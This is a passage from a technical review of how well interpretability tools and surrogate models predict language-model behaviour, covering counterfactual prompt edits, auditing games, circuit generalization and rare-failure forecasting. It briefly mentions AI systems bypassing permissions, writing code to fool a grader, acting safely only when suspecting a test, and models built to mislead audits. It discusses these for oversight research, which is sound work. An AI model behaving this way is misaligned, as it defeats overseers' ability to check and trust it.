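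Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because all three had been useful in *auditing games*, in which an investigator looks for a behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

### No gain over the transcript

None of the tools helped. These are the scores for the claims about Gemma, with three different models as the reader.

| What the reader has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
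|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Every tool lowered every reader's score, though the drops were tiny for Claude and GPT-5.5. Claude models had also run the investigations and chosen the claims, which might have given a Claude reader an unusual advantage without tools, so it matters that the other readers' scores fell too.

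Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to make the tools work. They varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64, and the difference between Claude's score with the tools and its score with the transcript alone ranged from −0.012 to +0.004. They gave the reader the natural-language autoencoder's text for every token of some short transcripts. They also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the instructions for each tool. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma, and with a target that reasoned in writing before it answered.

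A transcript-only score of about 0.81 seems to leave room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some edits may have effects that no reader could predict without running the edited prompt.

### Descriptions that leave out the cause

To find out why the tools didn't help, Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's text for 479 edits that had changed Gemma's behaviour. A language model checked whether any of the text the reader saw stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for three edits (0.6%). When it checked the text for every token in the transcript, instead of only those the reader had chosen, the figure rose to 1.2%.

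Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. They contained some information, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, because the reader could already see most of that information in the transcript. An activation oracle can have the same problem. Bauer and colleagues warn that an oracle may do well on a test by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that, which doesn't help a reader who already has the text.

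The tools sometimes changed the reader's mind for good reason. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The reader had to judge the claim that the recommendation would change if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's text contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can and can't generate text, so the reader lowered the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25, and the recommendation did stay the same.

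In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped it from looking up "xqc". The autoencoder's text was about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the reader concluded that the default didn't matter and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

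Overall, the tools made readers more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, their accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

This also suggests why the same tools do well in auditing games. A model with a secret word has that word in its activations but not in its prompt, so anything in a tool's output that is missing from the transcript is a good clue. In the randomNum case, the names max and min are already visible in the prompt, and the reader needs to know whether they caused the mistake.

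### When asking the model would have been enough

A tool can also look useful because the comparison was too easy. To study this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow known rules. Each copy is given ten facts, such as a car's price and colour, and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy the car. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of those facts. A third of the copies learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third to give a false reason based on facts the rule ignores, and a third to give only the decision.

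A reader saw ten of a copy's decisions and predicted 90 others. The table shows the percentage of these predictions the reader got right with different kinds of extra information.

| Extra information | Copies with true reasons | Copies with no reasons | Copies with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own reasons, when prompted | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
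| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the model's answer toward yes or no. Relevance patching is a related method. Circuit tracing is a search for the chain of features that led to the output.

On the copies that give true reasons, relevance patching adds 6.4 points over the ten decisions alone, but asking those copies for their reasons adds 8.8. A test that used only these copies and compared the tool only with the ten decisions would make it seem necessary, when asking works better. Zhong and colleagues use the term *elicitation confounder* for cases where a tool seems to reveal something hidden inside a model but prompting would have brought it out.

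They also give a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the reader has seen, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The term I is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y once D, V and X are known. If the tool only repeats the stated reasons, I is zero and the tool can't improve on the best prediction made without it. If I is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points.

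Real readers don't make the best possible use of the information they have, so a tool could still help them by making that information easier to use. That may have happened in Pando. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions scored 78.5% on the copies with false reasons, almost the same as the reader with relevance patching. The program had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a tree, but it used nothing from inside the model. On the other two groups, the reader with relevance patching scored about three points higher than the program.

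Among the tools, only relevance patching and gradients gave reliable gains. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason when they checked what made the scores vary between facts. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% in the gradients' scores, but about 2% or less in scores based on sparse autoencoder features. Those features mostly reflected what was in the input, which fits the CHIVE result.

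Trying gradients on CHIVE's claims would be useful. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment, but gradients only estimate the effect of a change. They may not do as well on CHIVE as on Pando, because Pando's rules depend on a few labelled facts, while Gemma's mistake with randomNum depended on a combination of names in a long script.

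### Claims about what a model believed

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviours CHIVE finds are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in a model's activations. Anyone who can sample the target model can answer CHIVE's questions by running the edits, but the tools are most needed when no such check is possible.

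Developers often use these tools for system cards, the reports they publish about a new model. The claims there tend to be about the model's beliefs, such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues argue that such claims usually imply something about the effect of an edit, even though they don't mention one. This example is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions had it thought doing so was wrong. Their results suggest that activation-reading tools provide limited evidence for that implied claim. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

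Samuel Marks, one of the study's authors, defends the tools in a comment on its forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026). He expects them to help most where prompt edits are impractical. A model might, for example, avoid harming someone only because it suspects a test. Checking this with edits would require a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is hard to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that their tool can detect such suspicions. The text it produced mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for ordinary use, and less often when they made the evaluations more realistic. But a model can suspect a test without that suspicion affecting its behaviour.

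Marks still thought that the tools could have helped on CHIVE's claims. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story, it included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned the show's fame. The model chose the show mostly because it came first in the list. When the show was moved to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool could in principle have shown that the show's position was salient to the model.

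Another defence is that the tools suggest hypotheses for people to test by other means. The natural-language autoencoder helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The cause was that Claude's training data contained translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of this behaviour and three others from the autoencoder paper, without the causes. For every behaviour, both models included the right cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, a language model's guesses seem a sensible comparison for any tool meant to produce hypotheses.

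### Training a model to predict the effects of edits on itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The model sees a conversation that includes its own response, then answers yes or no to a claim about the effect of an edit. This resembles training a behaviour forecaster, but on a far wider range of behaviour. The larger model also ran its own investigations, so its improvement can't come from copying a stronger investigator.

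On new investigations, both trained models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training. On the unfiltered claims they scored slightly higher than it did, mainly where the cause was vague. The trained models may therefore have learned the target's habits rather than a better way of finding causes. That would fit the finding that another model learned just as much from the same claims.

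The training carried over to two tests with planted hints, which weren't in the training data. In one, users gave their own opinion before asking who was at fault in a Reddit story. In the other, exam questions came with hints about the answer. The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint.

| Model and type of hint | "Yes" when the hint mattered, before and after training | "Yes" when it didn't, before and after training |
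|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Qwen3-8B said yes to almost everything before training. It learned to tell the cases apart, though not very well for exam hints. The larger model still said yes too rarely, but its AUROC improved more than these figures suggest, so it ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers show.

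### Training the explanations themselves

An explanation is more useful than a yes or no about one edit because it might point to a cause the user hadn't considered. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that helps a reader predict their answers to other prompts. In one version, the prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the reader used the model's reasoning to predict its answer without the hint. When the reader was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the hint's influence. Hase and Potts then trained the model on the rewrites that led the reader to predict correctly.

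They scored this version by

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influential hints detected}\times(1-\text{false alarm rate})}$$

and report a gain of 35 points. On a task about the logical relation between two sentences, the share of influential hints that the reader detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, the trained model argued that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, then wrote that it would answer "no" to match the user's opinion.

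In the other version, the reader predicted the model's answers to general questions related to the original, and the reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The two gains were measured differently, so the gap between them isn't exactly 33 points. Even the small gain overstates the improvement in the reasoning, because on two of the four datasets a reader who didn't see the reasoning also improved, as the model's answers had become more consistent.

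The benefit of training on hints extended to new kinds of encouraging hint, but not to the general questions. The score for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for encouraging hints rose from 34% to 72%. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence, so a good result with hints is weak evidence that a model can explain the rest of its behaviour.

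Karvonen and colleagues also trained their two models on CHIVE's written explanations. On new investigations, the untrained models' explanations didn't help any of five readers. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described the effects of particular edits and were often wrong. After this training, Qwen3-8B's explanations of its verdicts on the Reddit stories attributed the verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of cases where it hadn't.

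Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that explanations from models without special training helped all five of their readers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in the tasks. Most of Mayne and colleagues' questions were about tables with a few features, such as a patient's age, so an explanation that named the important ones would be relevant to many edits. The behaviour in a CHIVE transcript can have dozens of possible causes. CHIVE also selects for unexpected behaviour, which a model is likely to explain wrongly if it gives the reasons people would expect. Testing the same models' explanations on the ordinary behaviour that CHIVE screens out would show how much of the difference comes from that selection.

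## Agreement on tested inputs and failure on new ones

A predictor can match its target closely on one set of inputs and badly on another, so a fidelity score is specific to the inputs it was measured on. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for a network that predicts house prices agreed with the network much less for the lowest incomes, which the surrogate hadn't been fitted on. Levy and colleagues' forecasters did poorly on a new dataset until they had trained on it.

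Even a perfect score has a limited meaning. Suppose a predictor disagrees with its target on a share p of the inputs from some source. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the predictor and the model agree on all 3,000 tested inputs, the upper bound on their disagreement rate, p, is about 0.1%. For a chatbot that gets a million requests a day, they could still disagree up to about 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million inputs with no disagreements.

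The inputs have to be independent, and the researcher has to fix the predictor before testing it. Gondil's 900 refusal tests, for example, were 300 requests with two paraphrases each. If a predictor had got all 900 right, the safer bound would be 1%, based on 300 inputs, rather than 0.33%, based on 900.

The bound also applies only to inputs from the same source as the tested ones. Finding no errors on 3,000 English requests does not limit the error rate on French requests. If a tenth of next month's requests are in French, the predictor could be wrong about all the French ones.

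### Small models that match brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models small enough to study closely. The models learned to complete strings of nested brackets. After "([]{", for instance, the only closing bracket allowed is "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. The depth is the number of brackets still open.

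The training data had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a depth of up to 10. Friedman and colleagues then tested the models on three kinds of new string:

- strings with a familiar arrangement of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types, such as "[]()" when the training data included "(){}"
- strings with a new arrangement
- strings with deeper nesting than any in training

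They scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket. The models' accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect on the first two kinds and about 75% on the third.

Each model had two attention layers. The first seems to compute the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the last bracket still open. To do this, the second layer gives each position a *query* and a *key*, which are lists of 32 numbers. The better an earlier position's key matches the current position's query, the more the model attends to that earlier position.

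Researchers often simplify keys and queries to make them readable. Friedman and colleagues did this in two common ways, using 1,000 training strings. In one, they used *singular value decomposition* to find the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, and kept only the first few. In the other, they used *clustering* to sort the keys and queries into groups, and replaced each one with the centre of its group. They then ran the model with the simplified versions and compared its predictions with the original model's.

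When reduced from 32 dimensions to four, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it diverged considerably, although the original was still almost always right. Someone who studied the four-dimensional version would therefore have greatly underestimated how much of the general rule the original had learned. Simplifying the model by clustering had the same problem.

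The errors suggest that the simplified versions failed on new arrangements because they kept whether a depth was odd or even but lost some precision about the exact depth. Odd or even depth is a prominent feature of the keys and queries because there is always an even number of brackets between a matching pair. On new arrangements, the simplified versions tended to attend to a bracket that was wrong by a multiple of two positions. Singular value decomposition keeps the directions that vary most, which aren't necessarily the ones the model needs on harder strings.

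Friedman and colleagues treat new arrangements as a test outside the training distribution, but their appendix shows that almost every fresh string from the training source has a new arrangement, because so many are possible. The results on fresh strings were nearly identical to those on long strings with new arrangements. The near-perfect score came from an unusually easy set of short, familiar strings. An ordinary random sample would have exposed the failure on new arrangements, but not a failure on deeper nesting, because the training source has no deeper strings.

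The third simplification, *one-hot attention*, gives all of the attention to the position with the best-matching key and needs no data to fit. It matched the original model closely on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. At those depths, the original sometimes made mistakes because it gave too much attention to other brackets, even though it gave the most to the right one. One-hot attention gives the other brackets none, so it overstates how well the original handles deep nesting.

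### Completing code in a new language

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with somewhat larger models that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained these models on about 200,000 Java functions with a nesting depth of up to three, then simplified one attention head at a time. They counted how often the simplified model matched the original's prediction on characters the original got right.

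Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models hadn't seen. It did not clearly drop on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other parts of the context help predict the next bracket, so a less precise attention head matters less.

The drop in the new languages was largest for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, such as variable names. It was small for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from the characters just before them. Simplifying one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the new languages. This head seems to find an earlier use of a word and copy what came next, and the copying apparently depends on details that the simplification discards.

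An average over all characters would hide much of this, because programs are full of spaces and keywords. Counting only characters the original model got right also leaves out its mistakes, where agreement was lower overall.

### Larger models

These models were tiny by current standards, but similar failures occur in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied *circuits*. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that is supposed to do most of the work on a task. To test one, researchers overwrite the activity of the rest of the model with activity from a different prompt and check whether the answers survive. The score is

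$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. G is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with the circuit overwritten too. If the gap is 6 for the whole model, 5 for the circuit and 1 with everything overwritten, the circuit scores 0.8. Rai and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures whether the circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer, so it is closer to fidelity.

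In one task, the model reads a list of objects, each in a lettered box, and must then say what one of the boxes contains. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object on the list scored 0.93 on other questions about that object, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

They compared 126 pairs of task variants like these in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, finding a circuit for each variant and testing it on the other. Both circuits transferred in 40 pairs, only one did in 80, and neither did in 6. For some tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, every circuit worked on every variant.

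Sparse autoencoder features can also fail on new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that show whether a question can be answered. Features that did well on the original dataset had widely varying performance on others, and the usual way of choosing features could miss ones that would have worked.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide more encouraging evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct. One task asks whether an item's price is between two amounts, so the model has to compare the price with each amount. Earlier research had found which activations carry the results of these comparisons. Huang, Tao and colleagues copied those activations from a test prompt into other prompts that the model answers correctly. If the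 answers to those prompts changed as the comparisons implied, they predicted that the model's answer to the test prompt was correct.

On ordinary prompts, the method based on causes had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.955 for a simple classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt. When the prompts used a different currency format, the classifier fell to 0.627 and the method based on causes fell to 0.856. Across five tasks, the method based on causes did best on 8 of the 10 changes tested.

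A predictor that scores lower on familiar inputs can be the better choice for new ones if it relies on what the target uses. The method needs someone to have worked out the mechanism first. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects for which only part of the mechanism is known, it did slightly worse than the model's own confidence on ordinary prompts (0.785 against 0.810). It also has to run the target on the new prompt, and it predicts whether the answer is right, not what the answer will be. The scoring details also mattered, as a version that looked at the first few words of the output instead of extracting the answer fell to 0.624 on the new currency format.

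### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A good score can mislead even when the source of the inputs stays the same, because some behaviours are rare. Wrongly ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests barely lowers a predictor's agreement rate, and a test with 3,000 requests will probably contain no example of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the true probability is far smaller than one divided by the number of samples, the observed rate is almost always zero. An observed rate of zero can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one that is ten billion times smaller.

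*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the target will misbehave on each request, which gives more information per request. A request that the target refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in a single run, but its *elicitation probability* is 0.001. The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to extrapolate to the highest expected among many more requests.

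Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

and they estimate C and α from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−4</sup>, and one in 1,000 has one above 10<sup>−3</sup>. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a quarter, so it should shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is 10<sup>−2.25</sup> (0.6%) for one request in 10,000 and 10<sup>−1.69</sup> (2%) for one in 100,000.

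A rare failure can become likely over many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests instead of only the ten worst.

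The average error across all test sizes was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Relying on ten values makes the result sensitive to which requests happen to be in the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time when the highest probability would exceed one half.

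The same approach might work for a predictor's errors. For each request, a researcher could estimate the probability that the target will do something the predictor has ruled out, and extrapolate from the highest values instead of counting disagreements. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and later requests come from the same source, and they did not study what happens when the sources differ. The assumption may not hold for people who try to misuse a model, because they change their requests when the first ones fail.

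### Inputs that nobody would write

LIME and ContextCite measure what matters in a text by removing parts of it, which can produce inputs unlike anything the target model receives in ordinary use. If a chatbot replies to a garbled request by asking what the user meant, a surrogate can score well by predicting which removals make the request unreadable, even though that has little to do with why the chatbot refuses some readable requests.

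In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unusual such inputs are to Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They took sentences from film reviews and changed words chosen by an attribution method. They called an altered sentence out of distribution if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of the original sentences, so about 1% of the originals would count too. The table shows the percentage of altered sentences that were out of distribution for the version of Gemma-2b trained to follow instructions.

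| Change to the chosen words | Words chosen by gradients | Words chosen by erasure | Words chosen by KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a small editor model | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rewriting by a larger editor model | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Replacement with a "mask" symbol | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |

Deleting the words that KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, ranks highest leaves a much stranger sentence than deleting the words that gradients rank highest. A test that compares methods by deleting their top words therefore mixes up how important the words were with how odd the sentence became. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that the ranking of attribution methods depended on how the words were replaced, but stayed consistent across their editor models.

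The results also depend on the target. For a copy of Gemma trained further on the review task, at most 2.3% of the altered sentences were out of distribution, even with mask symbols.

Fluent rewrites also have drawbacks. Replacing "dull" with "bright" in a review tests the effect of the opposite word, while deleting "dull" tests the effect of leaving it out, and a user may want to know either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that text written by a language model can contain hidden patterns that affect the target model's output. It adds that removing input can cause refusals unrelated to the task, or lead the target to answer from what it learned in training.

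In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) include this concern in their definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to meet two conditions. *Agreement* means that its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the input or the model's activations. *Validity* means that the model's training covered changes of that kind. Without validity, an attribution can accurately predict the effect of removing a word, but that effect may reflect only how the model handles unfamiliar text.

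One remedy is to train the model on masked text, as was done with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that learned to fill in randomly masked words. For this model, a mask is a familiar sign that a word is missing, so researchers can mask a word to test what it contributed. This doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way, unless researchers train it further. Masked text also isn't representative of what people write, even when it is a valid input, so a surrogate could agree perfectly with Steerling-8B on half-masked prompts and still be wrong about complete ones.

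Researchers have even built models specifically to mislead audits that rely on surrogates.

### Testing more widely

One remedy is to leave out a whole family of inputs when fitting the predictor and then test on that family. Levy and colleagues did this with claims involving numbers and with entire datasets. Such a test is much more informative than testing a thousand more familiar inputs, but it covers only the families someone thought of. One-hot attention passed a test on new bracket arrangements but failed one on deeper nesting, so passing one generalization test doesn't guarantee passing another.

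The number of families is usually small as well. If a predictor does well on five families chosen at random, the formula for a clean test gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of families where it would do badly. In practice, researchers choose families that are easy to collect, so even that bound may be too low.

Fitting the predictor to more kinds of input can help, and Friedman and colleagues expect it would have closed some of the gaps they found. It can also make an explanation look more unified than it is. Rai and colleagues looked for one circuit in Llama using a mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but it consisted almost entirely of connections from two circuits, one found for each task alone. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. They therefore recommend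 grouping inputs by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits, though they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

Another remedy is to search for inputs that make the predictor and target disagree, changing them step by step. A single disagreement refutes the claim that they always agree, but the search can't be used to estimate how often they disagree, because its inputs aren't a random sample. Jones and colleagues note that searches for rare behaviour can find cases that would never occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. If a researcher uses the disagreements to improve the predictor, the new version needs to be tested on a new random sample of inputs.

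Every fidelity score should come with the range of inputs it was measured on. "The rule matched the chatbot on all 3,000 English requests drawn at random from March's logs" is more useful than "The rule is 100% accurate", because readers can't use a score without knowing which inputs it covers. Separate scores for each kind of request would also show where the predictor is weak. The stated range goes out of date as people find new uses for a chatbot, so anyone relying on the rule in June should test it on a new sample drawn that month.

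## Using one language model to explain another

Many ways of explaining a model need more access than its developer gives. Sparse autoencoders and gradients require the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI keep private for their leading models. LIME requires only outputs, but running a thousand queries for each explanation soon becomes expensive. Researchers therefore often study an open or cheaper language model as a surrogate and assume that what they find also holds for the target model, even though the surrogate was not fitted to it.

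Philippe Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested this assumption in *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026, revised November) by comparing eleven models. They ran five themselves: an 8-billion-weight Llama and four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They could only query the other six, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### What an interface reveals

Some companies' interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In this study they returned 19 probabilities, from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. These are enough to recover one fact about the model's activations.

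At its last layer, a model has a list of numbers z that represents the prompt so far. Each token t has its own list, u<sub>t</sub>, and the token's score is z·u<sub>t</sub>, the sum of the products of matching entries. The log-probability of the token is

$$\log P(t)=z\cdot u_t-C,\qquad C=\log\sum_s \exp(z\cdot u_s)$$

C depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, so 19 probabilities don't reveal it. But it is the same for every token, and it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. For a true-or-false question, the log-odds are

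$$\ell=\log P(\text{true})-\log P(\text{false})=z\cdot(u_{\text{true}}-u_{\text{false}})=z\cdot v$$

Suppose "true" has a score of 5, "false" has a score of 3, and C is 5.2. The interface gives log-probabilities of −0.2 and −2.2. These aren't enough to recover the individual scores, but they differ by 2, just as the scores do. The log-odds therefore measure how far the activations point in the direction v, which separates the two answers.

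Deleting a sentence from the prompt changes the activations from z to z′ and the log-odds by Δℓ = (z − z′)·v, which is the sentence's attribution. The attribution depends on how much the activations change and how closely that change aligns with v. The interface shows only their combined effect.

The method works only if both answers are among the 19 tokens. When GPT-4.1 gives "true" a probability close to 1, "false" may not be among them. Chlenski and colleagues excluded such cases, so a typical comparison with GPT-4.1 used only 75% of the deletions and left out those where the model put the most probability on one answer. They also had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 models, whose interfaces don't provide probabilities.

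### Four kinds of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues define four measures, each a squared correlation between something in the surrogate S and something in the target T:

- *Prediction fidelity*, r²(ℓ<sub>S</sub>, ℓ<sub>T</sub>), compares the two models' log-odds on the same prompts.
- *Attribution fidelity*, r²(Δℓ<sub>S</sub>, Δℓ<sub>T</sub>), compares the effects of deleting the same sentences.
- *Mechanistic fidelity*, r²(m<sub>S</sub>, m<sub>T</sub>), compares an internal signal m, such as how much attention each model pays to a sentence. It requires access to the inside of both models.
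- *Cross-level fidelity*, r²(m<sub>S</sub>, Δℓ<sub>T</sub>), tests whether the surrogate's internal signal predicts the target's attributions.

The last is the most relevant to someone who studies the inside of an open model to learn about a closed one.

The tests used four benchmarks. BoolQ has true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages, ANLI has questions about how two statements are logically related, WinoGrande has fill-in-the-blank questions with two options, and RACE has multiple-choice questions about a text. For questions with more than two answers, the study used the log-odds of every pair of answers and a generalised form of r². The table gives the medians over all 55 pairs of models.

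| Benchmark | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| ANLI, hardest round | 0.520 | 0.291 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

Random variation in the models' outputs explains almost none of the shortfall in attribution fidelity. On BoolQ, GPT-4o's attributions from two runs correlated at 0.953, and the open models' attributions were identical across runs. Correcting every pair for this noise raises median fidelity only from 0.451 to 0.455. A hosted model can also change while keeping the same name. Gemini gave identical outputs in five repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier.

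Two models' attributions might also agree for trivial reasons. Chlenski and colleagues deleted instructions and questions as well as sentences from the passage, and deleting the question usually makes any model less sure of its answer. To measure this effect, they shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, on prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The shuffled attributions still had an r² of 0.175 with the other model's. For sentences from the passage, however, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the two models' answers do depend to some extent on the same evidence.

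### When both models are right

The first version of the study concluded that "models that agree on what the answer is often disagree on why". Its evidence was that prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity. The revised version shows that much of this gap comes from mixing questions whose answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false".

Suppose a surrogate and its target both correctly classify eight statements, four true and four false. On the true statements, the surrogate's log-odds are 4, 4, 6 and 6, and the target's are 4, 6, 4 and 6. On the false ones, each model's log-odds are the same numbers with a minus sign. The correlation is zero within each group, but r² over all eight statements is 0.92, only because both models give positive log-odds to true statements and negative log-odds to false ones.

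Prediction fidelity for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o was 0.66 over all BoolQ questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. These are the medians over all pairs of models, along with the number of pairs in which prediction fidelity was the higher of the two.

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Prediction higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
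| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer is true | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both models right, answer is false | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

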